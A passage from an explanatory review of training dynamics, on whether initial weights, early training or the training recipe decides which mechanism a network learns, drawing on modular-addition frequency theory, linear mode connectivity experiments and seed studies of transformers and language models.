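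Even on the favourable reading, more than half of the classifier's predicted survivors would be wrong in a network where 4 of 29 frequencies survive. If the classifier is right about 83.8% of survivors and 83.8% of non-survivors, it would correctly pick 3.4 survivors on average, but it would also pick about 4 of the 25 frequencies that do not survive.

A more informative test would be to choose the four frequencies with the largest initial signals in each new network and count how many survive. Four frequencies chosen at random would include about 0.55 survivors on average, so two correct out of four would be a clear success. The correlation of 0.85 and the intervention are good evidence that such a test would beat chance, but they don't show by how much. The classifier's accuracy adds little evidence without its base rate.

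### Frequencies inside a single neuron

The experiments with embeddings show that a strong start helps, but not why. He et al. derive an explanation for a simpler network, which has a single layer of neurons and no shared embedding for the numbers. Their main example adds modulo 23 with 512 neurons. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. To add x and y, the neuron adds their input weights and applies a non-linear function to the sum. It then multiplies the result by each output weight to get its contribution to that answer's score.

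Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one for each frequency. A neuron's random input and output weights therefore each contain all 11 frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude (its height) and a phase (how far it is shifted sideways). After training, each neuron's input and output weights contain only one frequency, which is the same for both.

Suppose a neuron's input weights follow the wave cos(ωx + φ), where ω = 2πk/p, and its non-linear function is squaring. Squaring the sum of the waves for x and y produces, among other terms, cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ), which depends on the sum the network has to find. An output wave cos(ωj + ψ) most strongly supports the correct answer, j = x + y, when its phase ψ is twice the input phase φ. The misalignment, D = 2φ − ψ, is 0 degrees if the phases fit perfectly and 180 degrees if the neuron supports exactly the wrong answers.

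While all the weights are small, He and colleagues show that the input magnitude a, the output magnitude b and the misalignment D of each frequency approximately follow three equations, in which a prime marks the rate of change:

a′ = 2p · a · b · cos D

b′ = p · a² · cos D

D′ = −p · (4b + a²/b) · sin D

(The proof gives the plus sign in the third equation. The main text of the paper has a minus sign there, which doesn't follow from the derivation.)

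The first two equations mean that when the misalignment is below 90 degrees, large magnitudes grow faster than small ones, and growth is faster the smaller the misalignment. Above 90 degrees the cosine is negative and the magnitudes shrink. The third equation means that the misalignment always moves towards zero, and moves faster when the magnitudes are large, so growth and alignment reinforce each other.

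Each set of equations involves only one frequency in one neuron, so the frequencies do not affect each other at this stage. One dominates only because it grows much faster than the rest.

### A worked example

The equations are easiest to solve if the phases fit perfectly from the start and the input magnitude is √2 times the output magnitude. This ratio is less arbitrary than it looks. The quantity a² − 2b² never changes during this stage, so as a frequency grows, its ratio of a to b approaches √2 whatever it was initially. With D = 0 and a² = 2b², the second equation becomes b′ = 2pb². Its solution is

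b(t) = b₀ / (1 − 2p · b₀ · t),

where b₀ is the initial output magnitude.

With p = 23, suppose two frequencies in the same neuron have output magnitudes that start at 0.020 and 0.018. By t = 1, the first has grown to 0.020 / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, and the second to 0.018 / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.10. The first was 11% larger at the start and is now about 2.4 times as large. The lead widens because the growth rate is proportional to the square of the magnitude. Under exponential growth, where the rate is proportional to the magnitude itself, the lead would have stayed at 11%.

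The formula can't hold for long, because it predicts that the weights become infinite at t = 1.09 for the first frequency and t = 1.21 for the second. The equations assume that the network still gives nearly the same probability to every answer. Once the weights are large enough to make some answers more probable than others, each neuron's correction depends on what all the others contribute. The proofs therefore cover only an initial stage, in which the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The figures for t = 1 illustrate how a small lead widens and are not a forecast of actual weights.

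The time at which a frequency would become infinite is still useful because it combines magnitude and misalignment in one number. Suppose the larger frequency leads by 11% in magnitude but starts with a misalignment of 60 degrees, while the smaller one is perfectly aligned. The larger frequency grows more slowly at first because of the misalignment, but it would still become infinite before the smaller one, at t = 1.18, so it wins. With a misalignment of 90 degrees, it would not become infinite until t = 1.32, and the smaller frequency wins.

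### What has a proof and what has a test

He and colleagues state the general rule as an observation from their experiments: the frequency with the largest initial magnitudes and the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron. This leaves open what happens when one frequency has the largest magnitudes and another the smallest misalignment. Their formal result, Corollary 6.1, doesn't cover that case because it assumes that all frequencies start with exactly the same magnitude and differ only in their phases. Under that assumption, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate, and with a probability that approaches 1 for large p, its magnitude soon far exceeds those of the others.

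The corollary also assumes very small initial weights, squaring as the non-linear function, training on every possible sum, and infinitely small training steps. Real training differs in all these respects. Networks that use squaring tend to train unstably, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. He and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Their ReLU networks still ended up with one frequency per neuron. When they started neurons with a single frequency k, only small traces appeared at multiples such as 3k and 5k.

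They also studied training that produces grokking, with a quarter of the sums held back and strong weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights. The frequencies still grew at different speeds while the network memorized its training examples. By the end of this phase, one frequency already stood out in each neuron, and weight decay then removed the others. This suggests that each neuron's dominant frequency is determined well before the network can answer unseen sums.

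A direct test is to calculate each neuron's winning frequency from its initial weights and compare it with the result of real training. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* for a 50-neuron network trained on all sums modulo 7, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. From the same initial weights, they also ran a simplified system that kept only the leading terms of the training equations. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified system reached the same frequency for 93% of these.

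With p = 7 there are only three frequencies, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The result is far above that, and it is the most direct evidence that a neuron's initial weights determine its frequency in a way that a simpler calculation can capture. But it is based on only about 25 neurons and excludes those that never settled on a frequency. Prediction should also be harder for larger p. If misalignments are random, the smallest of 3 is on average 45 degrees below the next smallest. The average gap falls to 15 degrees for the 11 frequencies of p = 23, and to about 3 degrees for the 56 of p = 113. Small errors in the equations could then easily change which frequency is predicted.

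The simplified system also had to run for as many steps as the real training, so it is closer to a lower-compute copy of the run than to a quantity read off the initial weights. Wang and colleagues prove a result closer to the latter. In their equations, the dominant frequency is the one whose magnitude would become infinite first without weight decay, and the time this takes depends only on the initial weights. With weight decay, the whole neuron shrinks to zero if even the fastest-growing frequency would take too long.

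The growth formula from the worked example explains this threshold. Growth is proportional to the square of the magnitude, while weight decay removes a fixed proportion of the magnitude. Below a certain size, decay exceeds growth, so a frequency that starts there fades. Wang and colleagues found that most neurons faded and only a few grew in their larger experiments, on addition modulo 113 with 2,000 neurons.

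### One neuron and the whole network

Predicting each neuron's frequency does not necessarily help to predict which frequencies the network as a whole will use. In the main experiment of He and colleagues, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. On average, about 46 neurons learn each frequency, and the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible, so anyone can predict that the network will use all 11 without looking at its weights. The assignment of frequencies to neurons does vary from seed to seed, and by predicting it, the theory predicts where in the network each part of the algorithm will be.

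In Ding and colleagues' networks, by contrast, frequency selection happens across the whole network. Only a few of the 29 frequencies survive in the embedding, and the set varies with the seed. The same is true of Nanda and colleagues' transformers, which used a handful of 56. Predicting which set survives is harder and more interesting, and the growth equations don't cover it.

The difference in architecture probably explains this. Without a shared embedding, each neuron has its own copy of every frequency, so a frequency that fades in one neuron can still dominate another. When neurons share an embedding, they all take their input from the same 128 coordinates, so a frequency that fades there becomes unavailable to all of them. This would also explain why the fitted equations for embeddings contain interactions between frequencies, while those for a single neuron do not.

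He and colleagues' network also does better when it uses every frequency, so nothing pushes the network as a whole to specialize in a few. They compared hand-built versions with 128 neurons and found a loss of 1.64 with one frequency, about 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11.

Ding and colleagues found that in networks with embeddings, more frequencies survive when the embedding has more coordinates or the clock has more positions, and fewer survive under stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, all of them survive, but the network fails to generalize. These settings therefore largely determine how many frequencies a network keeps, and the initial signals influence which ones.

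No one has yet connected the two levels. A theory of whole networks would have to use the initial weights of both the embedding and the later layers to predict which few frequencies remain. The embedding's initial weights alone don't determine this, since the 50 networks that started with the same embedding did not all keep the same frequencies.

### Beyond clock arithmetic

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of the growth equations from addition on a clock to all finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, in which every combination can be undone. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The 24 ways of rearranging four objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, and the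 order matters.

Every group has irreducible representations, the building blocks that correspond to frequencies in modular addition. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. In modular addition, each matrix in an irreducible representation is a single number that stands for a rotation, and each of these representations has its own frequency. Groups in which the order of combination matters also have irreducible representations with larger matrices.

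He and colleagues prove that, for every finite group, each neuron ends up with a single representation (together with its mirror image, as with frequencies) from almost any random start. This relaxes two restrictions of the earlier work, which covered only modular addition and required all frequencies to start with equal magnitudes. The new theorem still assumes that the activation function is squaring, that the network trains on every combination of inputs, and that its outputs stay small while the representations form.

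The theorem shows that each neuron will learn one representation, but not which one. A narrower result in the paper, for commutative groups only, shows that the neuron learns the representation with the largest initial magnitude if all phases start perfectly aligned and each representation is equally strong in the input and output weights. Corollary 6.1 covers the complementary case, where the magnitudes are fixed and the phases vary. In real random initialization both vary, and neither result identifies which representation the neuron will learn.

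The larger groups also make it possible to test whether a network learns a representation because it is strong at the start or because it gives the best final result. Modular addition with a prime modulus can't separate these explanations, because all frequencies are equally good at the end of training. In other groups, training increases a quantity that can reach higher values with small matrices than with large ones. If the final result determines which representation a neuron learns, neurons should prefer those with small matrices.

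In experiments with rearrangements of four objects, He and colleagues found that neurons learned representations with larger matrices more often than those with smaller ones. Larger matrices have more entries, so random initial weights give these representations more total strength, and training amplifies this early lead. The finding supports the view that initial strength matters more than final quality. But it describes only how often neurons learn each representation, and it applies equally to every seed because all seeds draw their weights from the same distribution.

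### A neuron that settles on no frequency

All these theorems depend on squaring, and there is now a proof that their conclusion can fail without it. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) asks whether training must lead a network with one ReLU neuron to a single frequency. One neuron can't solve modular addition, but it could still settle on one frequency, as the neurons in larger networks do.

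The counterexample starts with a neuron that responds to only one pair of numbers, 0 and 0. For every other pair, its input weights add up to less than zero, so ReLU outputs zero and the pair doesn't change the neuron's weights. The output weight for the correct answer, 0, is lower than the others, so the neuron's response raises the scores of wrong answers relative to the correct one. Training reduces this error by weakening the response until it reaches zero. After that, the neuron outputs zero for every pair, so no example can change its weights.

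These final weights are equal for every number except 0. A single spike like this contains every frequency in equal amounts, so with p = 5 each of the two frequencies has half the total strength, and with p = 23 each of the 11 has one eleventh. In a second construction, the neuron stays active forever and memorizes the answer to 0 + 0, and all frequencies again remain equally strong.

This construction breaks the assumption that the activation is the squaring function, which responds to negative sums as well as positive ones and so has no region where a neuron outputs zero. Memana also draws the initial weights from an ordinary bell curve, whereas the theorems require them to be very small. But the construction only restricts the weights' relative sizes, so it would still work if they were all made smaller. It does not settle what happens with smooth functions that are positive everywhere,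 or with optimizers other than plain gradient descent.

Memana shows that random weights have a positive probability of producing such starting points, though that probability may be tiny. For p = 23, the weights would have to leave the neuron inactive on 528 of the 529 pairs of numbers. In He and colleagues' ReLU experiment, each of the 512 neurons settled on a single frequency. The counterexample therefore rules out a theorem that covers every ReLU neuron, but it gives no reason to expect many exceptions in practice.

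It is also less of a problem for prediction than for the theorem. A neuron of the first kind ends up silent because it responds to only one pair of numbers and supports the wrong answers for that pair. The rule that the strongest and best-aligned frequency wins would fail for this neuron, but we can still predict its silence from its initial weights, where both features can be checked.

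## The view that early training settles the outcome

In modular addition, a frequency that starts out strong is more likely to survive, but isn't guaranteed to. On the second view, the initial weights at most make some outcomes more likely than others, and the first part of training settles the outcome. If so, copies of a network made after that point should learn much the same mechanism, even if they see the remaining examples in different orders.

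### The branching experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this on image classifiers with a branching experiment:

1. Draw random initial weights and train the network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and its own random alterations to the images, such as flips and crops.
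4. Compare the two trained networks, then repeat the experiment with other values of k.

If k is 0, the copies share only their initial weights, while if k is 2,000, they also share the first 2,000 steps of training. The smallest k at which the copies end up together is the step after which this noise no longer changes the outcome.

To decide whether two copies had ended up together, the researchers mixed their weights. An equal mixture takes the average of each pair of corresponding weights, and other proportions give other points on the straight line between the two networks. Each point is itself a network with an error rate E. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends:

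barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ (E(W₁) + E(W₂)),

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the trained copies and the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. The same formula with loss in place of error gives the loss barrier.

For example, ResNet-20, a standard image network, misclassifies about 8% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, and random guessing misclassifies 90%. If a mixture of two such networks does no better than guessing, the barrier is about 82 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues counted anything below 2 points as no barrier. Two networks with no barrier between them are linearly connected, which means they lie in the same region of low loss.

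Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one, even when the networks are very simple. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. It doubles its input whether the weights are 2 and 1 or −2 and −1. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. A barrier can therefore separate two networks that compute the same function.

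### When noise stops mattering

Only the smallest network, which reads handwritten digits, was stable from the start. In the others, the error between two copies made at step zero rose to the level of random guessing, so their initial weights did not determine which region they would reach. All of them became stable later, most within a small fraction of training. The table also shows when heavily pruned versions of the same networks became stable.

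| Network and task | Full network stable after | Pruned network stable after |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit network, MNIST | 0% of training | 0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

These figures are based on the error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point Frankle and colleagues tried.

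Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. But the results did not change when the researchers gave every ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copy a full-length training run and restarted the learning-rate schedule.

The region is settled after a small share of the training steps, but the network has learned most of what it will learn by that point. The 3% for ResNet-20 is 2,000 steps, and by then a network of this type already classifies nearly 80% of the test images correctly, compared with about 91.5% at the end of training.

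### From step zero to an early step

The branching experiment also helped explain why the search for winning tickets had failed in larger networks. When Frankle and colleagues heavily pruned the standard versions of the four larger networks and reset the surviving weights to their initial values, the subnetworks were 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full networks, about as bad as subnetworks with random masks or fresh weights. At this level of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network only if they were stable. The smaller or gradually increasing step sizes that Frankle and Carbin had needed to find tickets in larger networks also made the subnetworks stable.

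Frankle and colleagues therefore reset the surviving weights after pruning to their values at step k instead of step zero. Subnetworks that had failed from step zero now reached full accuracy, starting at about the same value of k at which they became stable. In ResNet-20 this took only 500 steps. But weights that have trained for 500 steps are no longer random, so such a subnetwork isn't a winning ticket in a lottery of initial weights. Frankle and colleagues call it "matching" instead.

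The link may exist because a mask suits one particular solution. Evci and colleagues found that tickets relearn the solution they came from. If noise can send a subnetwork to a different region, its mask may not fit the solution there. The full networks all reached full accuracy even though most were unstable at step zero, so stability seems to matter only when a network has few weights to spare.

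### Copies made before and after the transition

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained ResNet-20 for 200 epochs and made copies at various points. Copies made in the first epoch or two usually ended in separate regions. The barrier had almost disappeared between copies made after two to three epochs. The same happened when the step size stayed constant throughout, so the usual later reductions in step size can't explain it.

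Copies that ended in the same region still gave different answers for some test images, though for fewer images than copies in different regions did. The later in training the researchers made the copies, the more similar their answers were. The early transition therefore determined which region the network would end in, but not every answer it would give.

Fort and colleagues also measured how a training step on one image changes the network's outputs for other images. This pattern of influence, the neural tangent kernel, reflects which features the network treats as similar. The kernel changed quickly until the barrier disappeared, then changed at a slow, steady rate.

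To find out how useful these features already were, the researchers froze the kernel at different times and then continued training with a simplified, linear version of the network. Freezing it after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of freezing it at the start. But to match ordinary training, they had to wait 30 to 90 epochs before freezing it, so a network keeps improving its features long after its region is settled.

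*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the branching experiment on networks of this family and again found that the later the copies separated, the lower the barriers between them.

### What a few hundred steps add

To find out what early training might add to the initial weights, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, altered the early weights of pruned ResNet-20 networks in various ways and then trained them. If an alteration reduced the final accuracy to what the network would have reached from its initial weights, it had destroyed whatever the early steps added.

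They first tried keeping only the signs, which had been enough for the small networks of Zhou and colleagues. But networks with the signs from step 500 and the magnitudes from step zero did no better than networks with their original initial weights. Networks with the magnitudes from step 500 and the signs from step zero did substantially better. By step 2,000 the signs had become more useful, and the two combinations performed about equally well, though neither was as good as keeping both signs and magnitudes.

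Shuffling the step 500 weights within each layer also removed the whole benefit, even though each layer kept the same set of values. The benefit therefore depends on which connection has which weight. Exact values matter less, since networks from step 500 tolerated random noise about half the typical size of an initial weight, and networks from step 2,000 tolerated more.

This makes a short description of the early state harder to find, and Frankle, Schwab and Morcos doubt that anyone could reach such a state without training. But these experiments, like the tests of pruning before training, measured only accuracy, so a simpler property might still predict which mechanism the network learns.

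The early steps did not have to use the correct labels. The researchers first trained networks to recognize how far an image had been rotated, without giving them labels for what it showed. After 40 epochs of this, pruned networks could learn as well as they could after 500 steps (1.25 epochs) of ordinary training, so the labels made this phase about 32 times faster. Training on random labels gave no benefit. At least some of what a network gains early on seems to be general knowledge about images, which different seeds could well acquire in similar ways.

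### Critical periods

Older evidence comes from damaging the training data. In animals, poor vision during a critical period early in life can cause lasting harm. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a cataract by blurring all the CIFAR-10 images at the beginning of training, then trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur had lasted more than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal.

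The researchers also blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and there was little or none when it began much later. Turning the images upside down or swapping the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because the network learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist, but learns nothing about images from noise.

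Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the main result but undid most of the damage by resetting the step size. In the standard setup, the step size shrinks by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blurred images it is about a twentieth of its initial value. When Pawlak restored the initial value at the start of training on sharp images, the network almost caught up with one that had never seen blurred images. Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period with a constant step size, so the shrinking steps can't be the whole cause. But large steps evidently let a network replace much of what it learned early on.

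The outcome is therefore settled only as long as training continues in the usual way. Critical periods also can't explain why two seeds differ, because every seed receives the same blurred images. They do show that early features can be hard to replace, which is one way small early differences between runs could last.

### Tests since 2025 and on language models

The original branching and early-phase studies, from 2020, used image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made the test more precise and extended it to language models. They slightly changed the weights of one of two identical copies of a network, then trained both on the same data in the same order, so only that change could make them diverge.

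In ResNet-20, tiny changes at step zero, even to a single weight, led to large barriers. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. But a larger change, a tenth of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier when made halfway through training. So the point at which an outcome counts as settled depends on the size of the change.

Kwok and colleagues studied language models during fine-tuning, when an already trained model learns a new task. They took checkpoints of BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its original training and fine-tuned each on several language tasks. As in the image networks, changes made earlier in fine-tuning led to larger barriers. But more original training did not always make the models more stable, and on two of the tasks the checkpoint with the most training had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo,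 a larger language model, on mathematics problems gave similar results. A long first phase of training therefore doesn't settle the outcome of fine-tuning.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small GPT-2 models, with 124 million weights, from scratch for 9,536 steps, using eight seeds. They then repeated the training with only one change, replacing one of the 256 texts in the batch at step 200. They measured the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss along the line between two models' weights. It averaged 0.148 between the altered models and their unaltered twins, compared with 4.93 between models from different seeds. At the worst point on the line, a mixture of twins gave the correct next token about 14% less probability than the trained models did, while a mixture of models from different seeds gave it less than 1% of the normal probability.

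Whether the new text was fluent English or random characters made little difference. The models learned the inserted passage at first, but by the end of training the researchers could no longer detect any trace of it in the models' predictions. An early example seems mainly to have pushed the model slightly in an arbitrary direction.

This suggests that a small language model is already fairly resistant to a small disturbance 2% of the way through training. It doesn't show that the model's region is settled by then, because the twins continued to receive the same texts in the same order. A full branching experiment would give each copy a different order for the remaining 9,336 steps, which is a much larger disturbance. Speck and Shepard also disturbed the models at only one step, so their results can't show whether the models were more sensitive earlier.

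The order of the data may matter less for the general course of training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared language models trained on texts in random order with models trained on the same texts in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. In a statistical analysis, all the models went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Differences in stability between the orderings also shrank in larger models. But models that go through the same phases can still learn different mechanisms.

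### Same region, same mechanism?

Branching experiments show when a network's region is settled. They are evidence about mechanisms only if networks in the same region use the same mechanism and networks in different regions use different ones.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, argue for part of this link. They define two networks as having the same mechanism if both keep their performance under the same changes to the input. For example, a network that recognizes animals by shape still works when the background changes, but one that relies on the background doesn't. They trained some image networks on pictures with a small box whose position indicated the correct answer, and others on pictures without the box. A barrier separated the two types, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match as closely as possible.

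Lubana and colleagues conclude that a barrier implies different mechanisms, provided that it can't be removed by relabelling parts of the network, but networks without a barrier don't necessarily share a mechanism. Their definition of a mechanism is also coarse. Two networks that add with different frequencies would count as having the same mechanism if they responded in the same way to every change in the input.

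The best evidence that regions match mechanisms in language models comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). The researchers examined 100 copies of BERT that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All started from the same trained model and differed only in data order and the random initial weights of the output layer. The researchers grouped the copies by the barriers between them and found two clusters, one with only 12 models.

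They then tested the models on out-of-distribution pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat." Models in the small cluster got an average of 9.6% of these pairs right, compared with 30.1% in the large one, although their accuracy on ordinary pairs was almost the same (83.9% and 84.4%). The small cluster apparently relied on shared words and made little use of grammar. Even in the large cluster, most models got most of these pairs wrong.

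In a similar experiment on recognizing paraphrases, Juneja and colleagues followed the clusters during fine-tuning. Models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became less likely to leave it. This fits the view that the outcome is settled early, and they suggest that early checkpoints might reveal a model's final strategy. But BERT's long original training had left both strategies open, and the noise of fine-tuning determined which one each model learned.

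Other results in the same study weaken the link:

- On the paraphrase task, the clusters differed only slightly on the out-of-distribution test, with scores of 0.436 and 0.424. Ordinary test scores matched the clusters better.
- On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models were in one region. The single outlier did best on unfamiliar sentences.
- RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer training, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.
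- When the researchers trained the output layer alone before the rest of BERT, the clear clusters disappeared, while the scores on the trick pairs shifted only slightly.

Juneja and colleagues also connected models from the two clusters with a curved path along which the loss stayed nearly constant. The two strategies therefore count as being in separate regions only if the path between them must be straight.

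Barriers can also appear between networks that work in much the same way. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, but averaging the old and new weights blends two unrelated neurons. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) explain in *BUMP* that earlier researchers had removed the barriers between independently trained image networks by reordering neurons, at first only in very wide networks. Others later did the same for transformers with a broader set of relabellings. In Kiss and colleagues' ResNet-20 networks, large barriers remained at normal and double width.

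The GPT-2 models of Speck and Shepard show how misleading a barrier can be. Models trained from different seeds had enormous barriers between them, yet their internal activity in each layer was very similar once differences in coordinates were ignored, scoring 0.88 to 0.99 out of 1. Such a score could miss a difference in a small circuit, but the barrier alone is not evidence of one.

This objection is weaker for branching experiments, because the copies start with their neurons in the same order. Kwok and colleagues tried to reorder the neurons of their ResNet-20 copies and could not reduce the barriers at all. They also found that copies with larger barriers had less similar internal activity. A barrier between two copies of one network is therefore fairly good evidence that they differ in more than the order of their neurons. The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that they are the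 same, since copies without one still differed somewhat in their internal activity and, in Fort and colleagues' experiments, in their answers.

A more direct test would apply the branching design to a task whose algorithms are known, such as sorting. Under Gatmiry and colleagues' baseline settings, 26% of networks became two-stage sorters, so two unrelated networks would be of the same type about 62% of the time (0.26² + 0.74²). If copies made at step k were of the same type much more often than that, the weights they shared at that step would already make one algorithm more likely. Comparing copies made at step zero with copies made later would show how much of that agreement came from the initial weights and how much early training added.

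## The view that the recipe decides and the seed only draws

The third view is that the recipe determines which mechanisms a network can learn and how likely each one is, while the seed only picks one of them at random. This view involves comparing many runs of the same recipe, whereas the first two involve looking for the cause of an outcome inside a single run.

### Mechanisms a recipe rules out

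A recipe can make the seed irrelevant by making a mechanism impossible to learn. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The correct, hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler, linear rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules gave the same answer on the training questions, such as the one made from "The dog will chase the cat that can swim".

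The networks also had to copy other statements word for word. Some of these were centre-embedded, with one clause interrupting another, as "that can swim" does in the first example. All the networks answered familiar questions perfectly. When none of the copied statements were centre-embedded, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned the hierarchical rule, but when all of them were, the networks strongly favoured it. None of the copied statements showed how to form a question. However, predicting the verb after an interruption requires keeping track of its subject, and Qin and colleagues think this pushed the networks towards using sentence structure.

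Architecture can rule out a mechanism too. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network could succeed in training by checking that the parentheses were properly nested, as in (()), or by counting equal numbers of each kind. The two rules give different answers on strings such as )(, which appeared only in the out-of-distribution test. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nesting rule. Most counted, and the rest judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone.

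In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, no seed did well on longer numbers until the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, when successful runs suddenly appeared. On a counting task, one-layer networks of every width failed on long sequences, although they handled the lengths seen in training almost perfectly.

### Odds that shift with the recipe

When a recipe allows several outcomes, small changes to it can gradually shift their odds. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to do addition. As the networks grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% on longer numbers mostly rose smoothly, as did the average score of those runs, but the most common score jumped abruptly.

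Suppose a successful run scores 80% and a failed one scores 0%. If the chance of success rises from 45% to 55% between two network sizes, the average score rises only from 36% to 44%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 80%. Someone who trains one network of each size could easily mistake this jump for a sudden new ability. On the counting task, scores jumped this way with network size for seed 93 but improved steadily for seed 205.

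The runs also formed two clusters when the researchers measured the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer. They used this measure because it changes continuously. Under the original scoring, one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong, which might have created the two clusters artificially.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers used a ready-made one, Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with new random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

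| Share of exam questions in the data | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around or above 25% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the models near 0% had failed to produce answers in the right format, and the clusters differ mainly in whether a model relearned that format. A version of Qwen2.5 with three times as many weights relearned it consistently at 10%. All the copies kept most of their original trained weights, so the experiment is better evidence that data and size change the odds than of how much fully independent models would differ.

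A larger network doesn't always make the seed less important. Zhao and colleagues also trained 80 networks per recipe on the question-forming task. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, most three-layer networks scored around 70% on the out-of-distribution test and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed. Even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some networks learned the linear one.

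In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment, depth and weight decay had the largest effects, and the number of attention heads made no significant difference. Only 2% of two-layer networks leaned towards counting. Three-layer networks varied much more. Of these, 20 of the 90 almost always counted, and 13 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of the test strings. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but made nesting more common in those with two, so the effect of one part of a recipe can depend on the others.

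### Runs that never settle

The comparison with an urn assumes that every run ends with one definite mechanism. Qin and colleagues found many that did not. They tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation, the average change in out-of-distribution accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where T is the set of checkpoints and Accₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of about 60 percentage points, while one that stays at 95% has none.

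The stable runs in this experiment all ended near 0% or 100%, so each had learned one rule or the other. Unstable runs swung between high and low scores while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. Some kept swinging even as the step size shrank. The rule such a run appears to have learned depends on when training stops.

The recipe affected how many runs settled. Mixing statements that favoured different rules made more runs unstable. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the outcome depended on how many different sentence structures they had. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With about 5 to 20, many runs were unstable, and with at least 50, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

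These experiments also count against a simple version of the view that early training settles the outcome. On the original training data for this task, every run scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test when its training loss levelled off, so every network was using the linear rule at that point. The runs diverged only later. Their weights may already have differed in a way that determined this divergence, but testing their behaviour would not have distinguished them.

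### Consistency in language models

The best evidence that larger language models train consistently comes from *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025). They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. Each seed changed both the initial weights and how the training texts were shuffled and combined. Models of the same size usually reached similar scores and went through similar phases at about the same steps.

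Similar scores can hide different answers, so the researchers also compared each model's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the model from seed 0. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

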